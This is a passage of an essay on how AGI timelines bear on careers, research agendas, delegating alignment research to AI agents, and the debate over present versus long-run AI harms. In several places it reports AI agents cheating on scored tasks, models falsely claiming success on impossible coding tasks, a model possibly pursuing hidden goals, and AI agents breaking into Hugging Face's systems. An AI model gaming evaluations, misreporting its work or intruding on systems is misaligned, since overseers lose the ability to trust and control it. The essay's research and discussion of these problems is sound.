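80,000 Hours has moved towards earlier dates for AGI. In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), it announced that it would concentrate on AGI and do little or no research into careers in other fields. It reasoned that AGI might plausibly arrive within several years and that people could influence it most before laws and norms were in place. It also said that not everyone who wants to do the most good should work on AI, and that its decision would leave other fields more neglected.

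Even so, Todd doesn't tell people to plan only for the next three years. The table applies Ord's correction for finishing too late to five routes, and shows how many times as valuable as useful work today each must be to be worth taking.

| Route | Time before it pays off | Value needed on Ord's forecast | Value needed on Greenblatt's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting work now | none | 1 | 1 |
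| Fellowship | 1 year | 1.05 times | 1.15 times |
| Doctorate | 5 years | 1.25 times | 2 times |
| Climbing a government ladder | 10 years | 1.7 times | 4 times |
| Founding a field | 15 years | 2.7 times | 8 times |

Greenblatt's column refers to full automation of AI R&D and assumes the same chance of it each year. The times are round figures, and the time for founding a field is only a guess. The correction is too harsh, as it was for Ord's book, because junior officials can draft rules and the founders of a field publish long before the field reaches full size. The correction also leaves out leverage, which would make the slow routes harder to justify.

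People who start now can find work sooner than they expect. *How I switched careers from software engineer to AI policy* describes an engineer who left a software job in 2023 and expected to need a few years to build skills and connections, but found a job in AI policy within three months. This is only one success, and the engineer cautions that it may not generalise.

Todd's plan for such a switch starts with a crash course on the main problems, organisations and views on timelines. Next, you talk to people at possible employers and ask what would put you in the best position for a job there in three months. Then you apply widely and use any spare time to make something that shows what you can do, such as software or a series of articles.

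He warns that many of these jobs have a lot of applicants per place. Someone who gets no offers can spend a year or two learning a useful skill in a start-up, in government or in another field. In surveys by 80,000 Hours, many of the organisations it considers effective said they were short of operations staff, whose work includes management, hiring, accounting and finding offices. Someone with ten years of business experience may therefore have more to offer next year than a new graduate who has read widely about AI safety.

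Fellowships usually last from three months to two years. They delay a career so little that short timelines are only a weak reason to avoid them, and they let people find out whether they like the work before committing to a longer route. Climbing the government ladder is much riskier. But if it gives a person ten times as much influence as her alternative, it is still worth 2.5 times as much on Greenblatt's forecast, before allowing for leverage.

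### The argument about doctorates

People argue most about the doctorate, which takes long enough for timelines to matter and gives a large advantage in some careers. Jad Tarifi, who founded Google's first generative AI team and has a doctorate in AI, advises against starting one. Shibu (2025), in *A Ex-Google AI Pioneer Says Getting a Ph.D. in Artificial Intelligence*, reports Tarifi's argument that AI's problems will be solved by the time a new student graduates, in five to seven years.

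*Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (2023), by an adviser at 80,000 Hours, takes a different view. The median Metaculus forecast for AGI was then July 2027, but the same forecast gave a 41% chance that AGI would take longer than a six-year PhD, and a 9% chance that it already existed. If it didn't, the chance of finishing before AGI was 41/91, or 45%. A PhD that made someone a little over twice as useful would therefore have been worth the delay.

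The adviser also objected to treating the degree as six years of lost work. A doctorate is often closer to a junior research job, and some students produce important research before they finish, although American programmes may begin with a year or two of classes. If a career requires a doctorate, skipping the degree means choosing a different career, which may suit the person better or worse, rather than starting the same one six years earlier. The adviser concluded that fit with a particular programme and supervisor usually matters more than the date.

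A reader replied that timelines could still matter even if fit matters a great deal. If AI is likely to arrive sooner, only people with an unusually good fit should start a doctorate, so fewer people should do one. The reader's argument is stronger, though fit is still a good guide to who should start a doctorate. A five-year doctorate keeps 80% of its full value under Ord's forecast and 50% under Greenblatt's, and the difference between a good and a bad supervisor could easily outweigh that drop. But if someone thinks AI is 80% likely within five years, the doctorate keeps only 20% of its value, and few differences in fit would make up for that fourfold drop from Ord's forecast.

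The kind of job matters as well. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* advises strong software engineers to apply now for jobs that support experiments, even without a machine-learning background. It describes a doctorate from one of the ten best machine-learning programmes as a route to leading research. *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* argues that the alternatives are usually much worse training for research leads, but accepts that a doctorate isn't the best preparation for most other roles. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* points out that employers in machine learning care about evidence of good work, not degrees. These last two can both be right, because a doctorate can be good training even if employers don't value the credential.

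*You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* notes that a student can also leave early if AI looks closer than expected or a better opportunity comes up. That makes a doctorate less risky than the table suggests. A student who reviews her plans every year and leaves after two has risked two years rather than five, and may have gained papers and contacts. But leaving may upset her supervisor, and a job that is open today may be gone by then.

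### What an early bet can cost

Most evidence that timelines have changed people's plans is anecdotal. Landymore, in *AGI In the Sky*, retells a Forbes report about a student who left MIT because she feared AGI might kill her before she graduated. Stories like hers are memorable because they are extreme, so they are a poor guide to what most worried students do.

Dropping out near the end of a degree is much harder to justify than declining to start one. In tlevin's model, if early work counts three times as much as later work, a new two-year degree has to double a person's effectiveness to be worth starting. For a student with one year left, the degree is worth finishing if it makes her a third more effective. *How do I plan my life* includes advice against leaving college without an excellent alternative. The adviser suspects degrees may become more useful as signals to employers, because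 AI will help weak applicants do well on work tests.

Someone who expects the next two years to be decisive may be tempted to overwork. Suppose long hours raise her output by 30% for two years and leave her unable to work in the third. She gains 0.6 years' worth of work if AI arrives after two years, and loses 0.4 if it arrives after the third. Judged by output alone, the extra hours make sense only if she thinks AI is more than 40% likely to arrive within two years. If work counts three times as much when AI arrives early, the threshold falls to 18%. Many people who expect AI soon would put the probability above that, so the multiplier that makes a master's look worse also seems to justify burnout. This calculation leaves out her health and the chance that exhaustion worsens her judgement just when she faces the important decisions.

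Savings are easy to neglect for the same reason. If a 25-year-old stops saving $10,000 a year for five years, she will have about $305,000 less at 65, assuming a 5% annual return after inflation. Money could matter more after transformative AI, even though she might expect it to mean little. Todd describes economic models in which full automation first raises wages and then makes them collapse, which would leave people dependent on investments or public support. Before then, savings would also let her take a badly paid fellowship or leave a job at short notice.

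Acting on a forecast of AI timelines is least risky for people who can undo their choices. A student who takes a leave of absence can work on AI for a year and still return to her degree. Someone who resigns from a government post, spends her savings and moves abroad is risking much more on the same forecast.

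## How should timelines affect the choice of research?

Someone who has found a research job still has to choose a question, and her timeline should influence that choice. One question may yield useful results next spring and another not before 2045. Questions also differ in how much they assume about the AI that will eventually transform the world.

### Research with short and long payoff times

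Much safety research deals with present AI systems. It includes evaluations, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and plans built from existing techniques. Results usually come within a year or two, and sometimes within days. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to search for ways to train language models out of deception, flattery and eight other faults. They limited each search to 48 hours and think the approach could become practical in the near term.

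Other researchers look for results that hold for any AI, however it is built. Agent foundations, for example, is the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals and make decisions. In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, Nesov (2025) argues that it is worth doing now, but accepts that such work may have no hope of becoming practical for decades if humans do all of it.

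Research can also prepare institutions. Lawyers draft rules for AI, engineers work out how countries could verify a treaty, and others study how a small group might use AI to seize power. Taylor and MacAskill hope that another decade or two of work would produce much better ideas on this last subject. Even then, a parliament or a company board would have to act on the findings. *We won’t solve post-alignment problems by doing research* predicts no meaningful progress in the next ten years on the philosophical problems that would remain even if AI were aligned, and recommends work that makes somebody more likely to solve them later.

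### Obsolete or too late

Work on present systems is easier to direct, because researchers can test an idea on the system it concerns, but the work can go out of date quickly. For example, AI systems had nearly saturated METR's original task set a year after the first results. The tasks were worth writing, but they would be of little use for measuring AI in 2035.

Foundational ideas can last longer. In 2018, years before today's chatbots existed, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, in which two AI systems argue about a question and a person judges. They intended it for AI too capable for people to check directly. Eight years later, *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, including Irving, 2026) still treats such methods as a leading candidate for supervising AI systems that do research. It also explains that no existing version can properly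 combine pieces of evidence that might all be wrong for the same reason.

MIRI published a research agenda on the foundations of agency in 2014. In January 2024 it announced that it would prioritize policy and public communication over research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed soon enough.

A simple model shows how the two risks compare. Suppose research matters only if it is finished, and still applies, when transformative AI arrives. A project on present systems takes one year, and each year there is a 15% or 30% chance that a new way of building AI makes it useless. A theory takes ten years and never goes out of date. The table gives the chance that each is finished and still applies when transformative AI arrives, assuming the same chance of arrival every year.

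| Forecast | Present systems, 15% yearly risk of obsolescence | Present systems, 30% yearly risk | Ten-year theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | 19% | 9% | 64% |
| Greenblatt (full automation of AI R&D) | 37% | 20% | 25% |
| Invented forecast, 80% within five years | 44% | 28% | 4% |

Under Ord's forecast, the theory is at least three times as likely to be useful as the short project. Under Greenblatt's, which of the two is more likely to be useful depends on how fast techniques change. Under the last forecast, the theory would have to be 7 to 11 times as valuable as the short project to be worth starting.

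The model overstates the case for the theory in two ways. First, it assumes that the theory succeeds. Theories often fail, and if half of them do, the numbers in the last column should be halved. Second, it compares the theory with a single short project, but a researcher could complete ten one-year projects in the time the theory takes, and her latest one would usually be up to date. The theory is therefore a good choice only if it could do something that no series of short projects would achieve.

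### The case for leaving research to later AI

A newer argument is that much research of every kind should wait, because AI will soon do it faster. Many safety plans already count on AI to do alignment research. *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment* finds this idea central to the plans of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and to several independent plans. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, considers alignment research an especially important use of AI labour, because there may be a lot of hard work to do, little time, and few people able to do it.

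If the premises hold, the argument is strong. Suppose a project started in January 2027 would take a person four years, and AI that can do the same work ten times as fast arrives in January 2029. If everyone waits for the AI, it finishes the project in late May 2029. If the person starts at once and hands over a half-finished project, the AI finishes in mid-March, so her two years of work bring the result forward by about ten weeks.

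The premises are demanding, though:

- AI must be able to do the research well as well as quickly.
- It must reach that point while there is still time to use the results.
- People must be able to tell good results from bad ones.
- Whoever controls the AI must spend enough computing power on safety.

The second premise may fail even if AI becomes an excellent researcher in general. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that training on tasks with automatically checkable answers may make AI better at capabilities research than at alignment research. Alignment would then fall behind just as AI development speeds up. METR found that development has already sped up at Anthropic. *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment* casts doubt on the last premise, that companies will devote their resources to alignment when the time comes.

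### What AI agents could do in 2026

Chen and colleagues provide the best evidence that AI can already do some alignment research. For each of their ten faults, they had five Claude Opus 4.8 agents work in parallel to improve a small open model. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and tried again. The score combined three to five benchmarks so that an agent could not do well by neglecting one of them. The researchers rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

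The agents made progress on all ten faults. Models trained with their top methods beat the untrained models on benchmarks the agents had never seen. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In a separate trial on a far more capable model, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

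Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, giving them up to eight hours each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults that the researchers tackled, after an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the check on general ability and scored above zero. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150. But the comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while each agent result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

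All of this concerned faults that people already knew how to measure. Anthropic's August announcement, *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), had a bolder title than the paper has now. The paper's title adds "well-characterized", which is a fair correction.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on research that has no score to improve. They took questions from two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model is given data unlike its training data. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power to write a paper answering each question. The original authors then reviewed the agent's papers as they would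 any conference submission.

They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own, but they abandoned promising ideas after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach, and both stopped with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in a similar way on one of the questions, although it ran out of money in just over two days.

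Two questions are too few to show how often agents fail. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. But bias alone is unlikely to explain the low scores, because the agents' own AI reviewers never accepted the drafts either. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models.

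Both studies used the same model, so the task probably explains much of the difference. Chen and colleagues' agents had a set criterion for success and could try again every hour or so. The agents in the other study had to decide what evidence would settle a question and when to give up on an answer.

### What is worth doing first

When a good way to score the work already exists, human direction seems to add little. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from ideas written by researchers and 30 from the agents' own choices, and the two groups did about equally well. But Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning Autoresearch* that people matter a great deal when the agent has to create the test. They asked a Meta model to build benchmarks for AI research agents, with varying amounts of human help. They wanted the benchmarks to be hard, so lower scores in the table are better.

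| Human direction | Score of the model that built the benchmark | Score of Claude Opus 5, which played no part in building it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 98 |
| One sentence on what to test | 84 | 83 |
| Detailed instructions and selected sources | 44 | 66 |

The guided rows are for a benchmark on whether a paper's authors have answered their reviewers' criticisms. On another benchmark, about dead-end research ideas, detailed help lowered Claude Opus 5's score only from 91 to 84. Li and colleagues ran the unguided condition just once, and the agent in that run chose its own topic, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, the results suggest that a researcher who wants to use AI later should write a precise account of the problem now and attach the relevant evidence, since a sentence naming the topic may not help much.

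Ways to check results also become more valuable. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) separates running alignment experiments from the conceptual work of deciding what to aim for and how to measure it. Cotton-Barratt argues that AI companies will automate the experiments anyway, because the same skills speed up capabilities research. So he sees little need to speed up that automation, and more need for people to specify what the experiments should measure. With a bad measure, thousands of automated experiments might produce AI that scores well but is less aligned than AI built on the researchers' best judgement.

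Some experiments should start early because nobody can speed them up. Suppose that 18 months of the four-year project is a study of how office staff come to rely on AI advice. If everyone waits until January 2029, the AI does the other 30 months of work in three months, but the study still takes 18, so the project finishes at the end of September 2030. If someone starts just the study in January 2027, the data are ready by mid-2028 and the AI can finish the project by the end of March 2029. Starting the study early saves 18 months, whereas doing two years of ordinary work early saves about ten weeks. One reader of Nesov's post gives the real example of ageing research, which mostly consists of collecting data about very slow processes. Collecting those data now will give a later AI more years of data to use.

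Nikola Jurkovic, another reader, suggests that large engineering projects can usually wait because AI will reduce the effort engineering takes relative to other work. Software that people need before then is an exception. David Africa, who reviewed one of the agents' papers for Kirgis and colleagues, similarly thinks funders should stop paying for more capacity to carry out research and invest in senior people with good research taste. He thinks AI can suggest mathematical versions of a safety problem but cannot yet judge whether one captures the right concern, and that this probably won't change within 18 months. Funders who followed this advice completely might run short of people with good taste later, since most researchers acquire it by carrying out projects.

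### Can an unfinished agenda guide AI researchers?

Nesov also expects AI to take over research, and he defends theoretical work on that basis. He argues that people can use even a hopelessly incomplete agenda to direct later AI systems. Without one, they would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement of which directions are promising. He therefore wants researchers to make as much partial progress as they can, even if AI is only months away. He thinks this matters most for subjects such as agent foundations, whereas interpretability already has a good chance of being useful soon.

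How much this matters depends on the value of an unfinished theory, which the earlier model set at zero if AI arrived first. If it is instead worth a tenth of a finished theory, then on Greenblatt's forecast the expected value of starting a theory rises from 25% to 32.5% of a finished theory's value. That is still less than the 37% for work on present systems with a 15% yearly risk of obsolescence, assuming a finished theory and a short project are equally valuable. The two options would have equal expected value if an unfinished theory were worth about 16% of a finished one, or about 42% for someone who thinks AI is 80% likely within five years.

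One critic of the post guesses that short timelines cut the usefulness of long-horizon research by a factor of about ten. He adds that theory takes time away from monitoring existing systems and from policy, and that a wrong theory could even mislead the AI. He also wonders whether theorists like the argument because it lets them carry on as before.

An agenda is useful in this way only if somebody carries it out. Jurkovic expects the leaders of AI companies to decide what their AI researchers work on, so he advises theorists to build credibility with them. One reader disagrees because companies sell access to nearly their best models, which lets outsiders pursue their own agendas. Others reply that companies may keep their best systems and most of their computing power once AI research becomes valuable enough. A theorist can prepare for both cases by writing up her work, including which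 approaches failed and why, so that a stranger could continue it. The write-up would also help a human student take over if AI comes late.

### Work that people cannot yet judge

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that people can safely delegate the most important alignment research to AI, even AI that isn't trying to deceive them. Many of the tasks in this research have no clear standard of success, and human judgement on them is systematically flawed. These include deciding how much a test of honesty reveals about a future model, or whether all the evidence together shows that a model is safe to release. Training an AI to satisfy human reviewers on such tasks would leave mainly the mistakes that reviewers don't notice.

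Combining evidence from AI-written papers is especially risky. Suppose a company thinks there is a 50% chance that its next model is secretly pursuing goals of its own. AI agents produce ten papers, each with a result that is twice as likely if the model is safe. If the papers are independent, the chance that the model is unsafe falls to about 0.1%. If they all rest on the same doubtful assumption, they may provide no more evidence than one paper, which would leave the chance at about 33%. Papers by copies of one AI are more likely to share a hidden error than papers by ten separate teams.

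Human scientists make such mistakes too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in an aether that carried light, until experiments and a better theory forced them to give it up. They could correct this mistake slowly without serious harm, but a company that releases a dangerous AI because of a mistaken safety assessment may not get a second chance.

Evidence of cheating is also a reason for some caution. Chen and colleagues caught their agents cheating in only 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a luckier score. But the tasks were feasible, and the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success 29% of the time.

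These objections apply much less to experiments with clear results. Carlsmith thinks experimental alignment work is easier to evaluate than conceptual work, and hopes that automating the experimental work will help with the conceptual work. Cotton-Barratt thinks that if AI could do the conceptual work well, the alignment problem would be more or less solved, but he sees no reliable signal of progress to train it on.

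Researchers can test how far to trust AI with such work before anyone depends on it. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving agents research problems that people solved after the agents' training ended, so that the right answers are known. They would also have non-experts supervise AI on tasks that experts can check, to see which methods of oversight help. Researchers could do both with present systems, and the methods that worked would still be needed if advanced AI took until 2045 to arrive.

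## Does attention to long-run risks come at the expense of present harms?

A researcher who spends next year on methods for overseeing superintelligent AI can't spend that year fixing a welfare algorithm that wrongly stops people's benefits. Critics of the AI safety field think governments face the same choice and are choosing badly. If they are right, work to prevent an AI takeover leaves some present harms unaddressed, and comparing early and late AI arrival doesn't account for this.

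### The case against dwelling on catastrophe

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. More than 2,000 people signed it. Three days after the letter appeared, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell replied in a statement from Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023).

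They accepted some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for AI-generated media. But they argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" drew attention away from the harms companies were already causing by exploiting workers, taking data on a massive scale, flooding the world with synthetic media, and concentrating power in a few hands. They also objected that describing AI as a mind shifts responsibility from the people who build it to the product. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their systems produce. They wrote that gig workers, artists and the people who filter disturbing outputs should have a say in such decisions.

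*Nature* made a similar argument that June in an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* (Price 2024) quotes the editorial's claim that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms, because it encourages investment and weakens the case for regulating them. The Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future* also points to environmental harms, including the estimated 360,000 gallons of water a day used to cool a medium-sized data centre.

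The critics are right only if talk of catastrophe changes what investors, companies or the public do, and that change reduces action on present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions both steps. ChatGPT, rather than worry about existential risk, may have set off the rush of investment, and the investment may then have increased that worry. Companies also have their own reasons to address present harms, because the harms can damage their brands.

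These doubts leave the critics' claim unproven but don't refute it. A company that protects its brand will mostly deal with harms its customers notice, and few customers meet the workers who label its data. But the 2023 letter is an odd example of talk that serves the companies, because a pause would have stopped them from training their next products.

### The case against waiting

Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, thinks *Nature* ignored a basic rule of risk management, which is that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. NASA's managers had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, while its engineers put the real chance at about 1 in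 100.

Price suggests that the acceptable risk from a technology that might kill everyone should be no higher than the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights. He calls this a very crude upper bound. Anyone who wants to set the risk aside must therefore show that it is extremely small, and Price thinks *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise to do so.

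The rule becomes absurd if applied mechanically. *Challenger* carried seven people. If a risk of 1 in 100,000 was acceptable for them, keeping expected deaths that low among eight billion people would require a risk of at most about 1 in 114 trillion, and nobody could show that any new technology was that safe. Price replies that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are very far from tiny, so the objection does not apply.

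Price's argument supports studying the risk now. It doesn't show how many people should study it, or that they should come from teams working on discrimination or fraud. He wants researchers and regulators to deal with both. He also quotes Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, who point out that decisions about a technology today can heavily constrain later ones. By the time a danger is obvious, the easier ways of avoiding it may no longer be available.

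### Four questions behind two labels

The dispute is partly a muddle over the labels "near-term" and "long-term". Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that researchers use them to combine four separate dimensions:

- **Capabilities:** whether the issue comes from current AI or from much more advanced AI.
- **Impacts:** whether the effects on society are immediate or much further in the future.
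- **Certainty:** whether the issue is fairly well understood or speculative.
- **Extremity:** whether to consider harms of every size or give priority to those that may be especially large.

Each is a matter of degree. The table places two real issues on all four. The first, an example from the paper, is how AI's demand for personal data is changing what people expect to keep private. The second is the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

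| Dimension | Changing expectations of privacy | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | current AI is enough | some of the most advanced AI then in existence |
| Impacts | may last for generations | within days |
| Certainty | hard to predict | it happened |
| Extremity | could affect whole societies | mainly one company's systems |

The privacy issue is near-term only with respect to capabilities, while the break-in is near-term in every respect except capabilities. Calling either one simply "near-term" or "long-term" would hide most of what a regulator needs to know.

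Prunkl and Whittlestone think the labels also lead people to argue past one another. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni used survey data to argue that experts did not expect superintelligence soon, and concluded that it posed no threat. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Nick Bostrom's case for worrying about superintelligence had never depended on it arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem in advance. Andrew Ng, another computer scientist, was explicit about feasibility when he compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

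They also warn that research may neglect issues that fit neither label, such as how present algorithms could entrench inequality for decades. But clearer terms will not end the dispute, because studying the most extreme risks usually means accepting more speculation, and people differ over how much they will tolerate. They also disagree about whether to help the worst off first and how much weight to give people not yet born.

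### Baum's proposal for a truce

In *Reconciliation between factions focused on near-term and long-term artificial intelligence*, Baum (2018) called the two factions "presentists" and "futurists", and proposed a different distinction that cuts across them. He argued that both include "societalists", who care about AI's effects on society, and "intellectualists", who mainly enjoy the intellectual challenge of building it. He urged the societalists on both sides to work together.

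He suggested three joint projects. Societalists could persuade more AI researchers to care about the effects of their work, do technical research that would make any AI more beneficial, and support policies that cover both present and future systems. He added that emphasising present AI would often help, because policymakers and most AI researchers were more interested in it.

The proposal works best where one measure serves both purposes. It is less useful to a foundation that can fund only one of two good applicants. It also mostly leaves out money as a reason for building AI. DAIR blames the race to build larger systems on the profit motive, and a company that builds AI for profit belongs to neither of Baum's new groups. Futurists who work closely with such companies may therefore find it hard to win the trust of Gebru and her colleagues, even if they agree about policy.

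### What alarming headlines do to readers

Researchers can test whether concern about catastrophe reduces concern about present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people, all American except for 1,500 Britons in the second experiment.

They randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductory texts, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, and the control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts differed in topic but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

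The table shows how much the headlines about existential risk changed the ratings. An asterisk marks results that were still statistically significant after correcting for the large number of tests.

| Rating | February 2024 (3,000 people) | May 2024 (3,000 people) | June 2024 (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
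| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms, if they occur (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but did not consistently reduce their worry about immediate harms. In the June experiment, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in May, which just missed significance after the correction (*P* = 0.051). It did not recur in the larger June experiment. The published figures for June imply a 95% confidence interval from about −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as May's is unlikely, but a small one is possible.

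The experiments also didn't test whether stories about extinction distract readers by displacing stories about present harms. A newspaper that prints five stories about extinction may have no room for five about biased hiring software. The control group read nothing, so the experiments measured only what alarming stories add to people's worries. Hoes and Gilardi also measured opinions immediately after a single reading, which shows little about the effect of years of coverage.

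*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a forum post, concludes from the study that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Both this conclusion and the study's title overstate the results, which show only a lack of consistent evidence for distraction. Hoes was more cautious in a comment published by the University of Zurich, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present problems.

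*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review from September, still calls the question contested. It accepts the experiments as evidence about individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) studied which messages mobilise people. They argue that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting public engagement, while messages about jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern about AI. If so, campaigners who fear extinction have a practical reason to talk more about present harms.

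### Lawmakers' time, money and research posts

Trade-offs between long-run risks and present harms are more likely in institutions than in public opinion, because people can worry about both at once but a parliamentary committee has limited time for hearings. However, the evidence about institutions is much weaker than the evidence about public opinion.

The record of late 2023, a few months after warnings about extinction became prominent, is mixed. President Biden's executive order on AI covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and job loss as well as dangerous capabilities. At the AI Safety Summit in Britain a few days later, three of the four round tables on risk concerned catastrophic dangers, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers had explained that other international and national bodies were already handling present harms. That division of labour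 is reasonable if those bodies do the work, but it meant heads of government gave most of their time to catastrophic dangers.

*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee concluded that fears about AI's threat to human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, though the committee could not rule out catastrophe. The article adds that both sides of this debate tend to overlook poorer countries. In Kenya, for example, misinformation campaigns did damage before today's language models existed.

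Funding for work on present harms grew during the same period. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1 million over three years, and in August 2023 it gave $1.1 million over two years, which raised the yearly amount by about two-thirds. Its support for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose from $570,000 over five years to $1.33 million over three. In November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for AI in the public interest but did not say when they would spend it.

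None of this shows how much the groups would have received if nobody had worried about extinction. Funding for AI safety has also become much larger, with Manifund's estimates implying an increase of roughly $1.3 billion between 2025 and 2026. Most of the increase comes from donors who might never have funded work on discrimination or labour rights, so little of it may have been diverted. But if even 5% would otherwise have gone to work on present harms, that work is losing about $65 million a year, more than a hundred times the yearly value of DAIR's 2023 grant from Ford.

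The trade-off is clearest for research jobs, because a person can usually hold only one full-time job. When 80,000 Hours decided in 2025 to focus on AGI, it acknowledged that other fields would become more neglected. But the total number of research jobs can still grow, and someone who joins an AI safety group might otherwise have gone into finance. A good test would be to track where new researchers came from and what they would have done instead, and to compare hours of committee hearings before and after the warnings of 2023.

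### Small harms that add up

So far, both sides have treated present harms and existential risk as different problems. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that present harms could lead to existential catastrophe. Under what she calls the decisive hypothesis, the danger is an abrupt event, such as a superintelligence taking over. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord likewise described existential catastrophe as a single decisive moment. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it cannot recover.

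She draws a comparison to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but their combined effect may be irreversible. In her account, a small disturbance spreads through connected systems, grows as failures set off other failures, and finally pushes the whole system past a threshold. In her thought experiment, set in 2040, several problems make one another harder to handle. AI has made propaganda so common that rational public debate is nearly impossible, criminals use networks of hacked household devices to attack power grids, surveillance makes citizens censor themselves, and automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.

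Suppose, using invented numbers, that a severe shock such as a war or a financial crash has a 2% chance of happening each year, and that a healthy society has a 1% chance of failing to recover from it. The risk of permanent collapse over 20 years is then 0.4%. If five AI-related harms each double the chance of failing to recover, that chance rises to 32% and the 20-year risk to 12%. Ending one of the harms would cut the 20-year risk to about 6%.

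If each harm instead adds one percentage point to the chance of failing to recover, the 20-year existential risk is only 2.4%. Ending one present harm cuts it to 2.0%, a reduction of 0.4 percentage points, compared with almost six in the first case. The difference depends on how strongly the harms reinforce one another. Kasirzadeh's scenario illustrates this reinforcement but does not estimate its strength.

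*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) makes the related but weaker claim that present AI can worsen other existential risks even if it never causes a collapse itself. The paper calls for estimates of how likely AI is to worsen these risks through each of the various routes.

Slow damage has little time to build up if transformative AI arrives in 2028. It has much more if AI arrives in 2045, so the accumulative hypothesis is a stronger reason to work on present harms for someone who expects a late arrival. Damage already done could still matter in 2028, though, because a government that few citizens trust would find it harder to respond to an emergency.

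Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak about AI's dangers, said that year that Gebru's concerns were different from his and not "existentially serious". On Kasirzadeh's account, some of those concerns may be existentially serious. But her argument would not satisfy everyone who works on present harms. Under it, those harms rank by how much they weaken society as a whole, so a biased lending program that ruins a few hundred families might rank near the bottom. Someone who cares about those families for their own sake would rank it much higher.

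### The Hugging Face break-in

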